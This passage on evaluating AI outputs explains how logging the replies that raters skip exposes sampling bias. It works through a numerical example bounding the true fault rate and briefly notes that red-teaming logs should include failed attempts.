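Any of these designs can include a log of what raters were offered, skipped and tried. Suppose raters receive a random core of 1,000 replies, 80 of them faulty, and skip 40% of the faulty replies and 10% of the sound ones, perhaps because faulty replies take longer to check. They will judge 876 replies and find 48 faulty, a rate of 5.5% compared with the core's actual rate of 8%.

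A log of skipped replies lets the organiser see that 124 are missing from what would otherwise look like a clean random sample. The true rate of faulty replies lies between 4.8%, if all the missing ones are sound, and 17.2%, if all are faulty. That range is wide, but the organiser can narrow it by sending some of the skipped replies to other people.

Whether raters skip all their work or only part of it also matters. At the two conferences, Saveski and colleagues assumed that reviewers who submitted nothing were just busy, and filled in their missing reviews with the average. When a reviewer completed only some reviews, they allowed that the missing ones may have been poor matches, and calculated a range of possible results. Similarly, a rater who evaluates no AI outputs is less of a concern than one who evaluates only the easy ones.

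For red teaming, the log has to include failed attempts, and testers may resist recording every unsuccessful idea. Software can save conversations automatically, but it can't record attacks a tester considered but didn't try.
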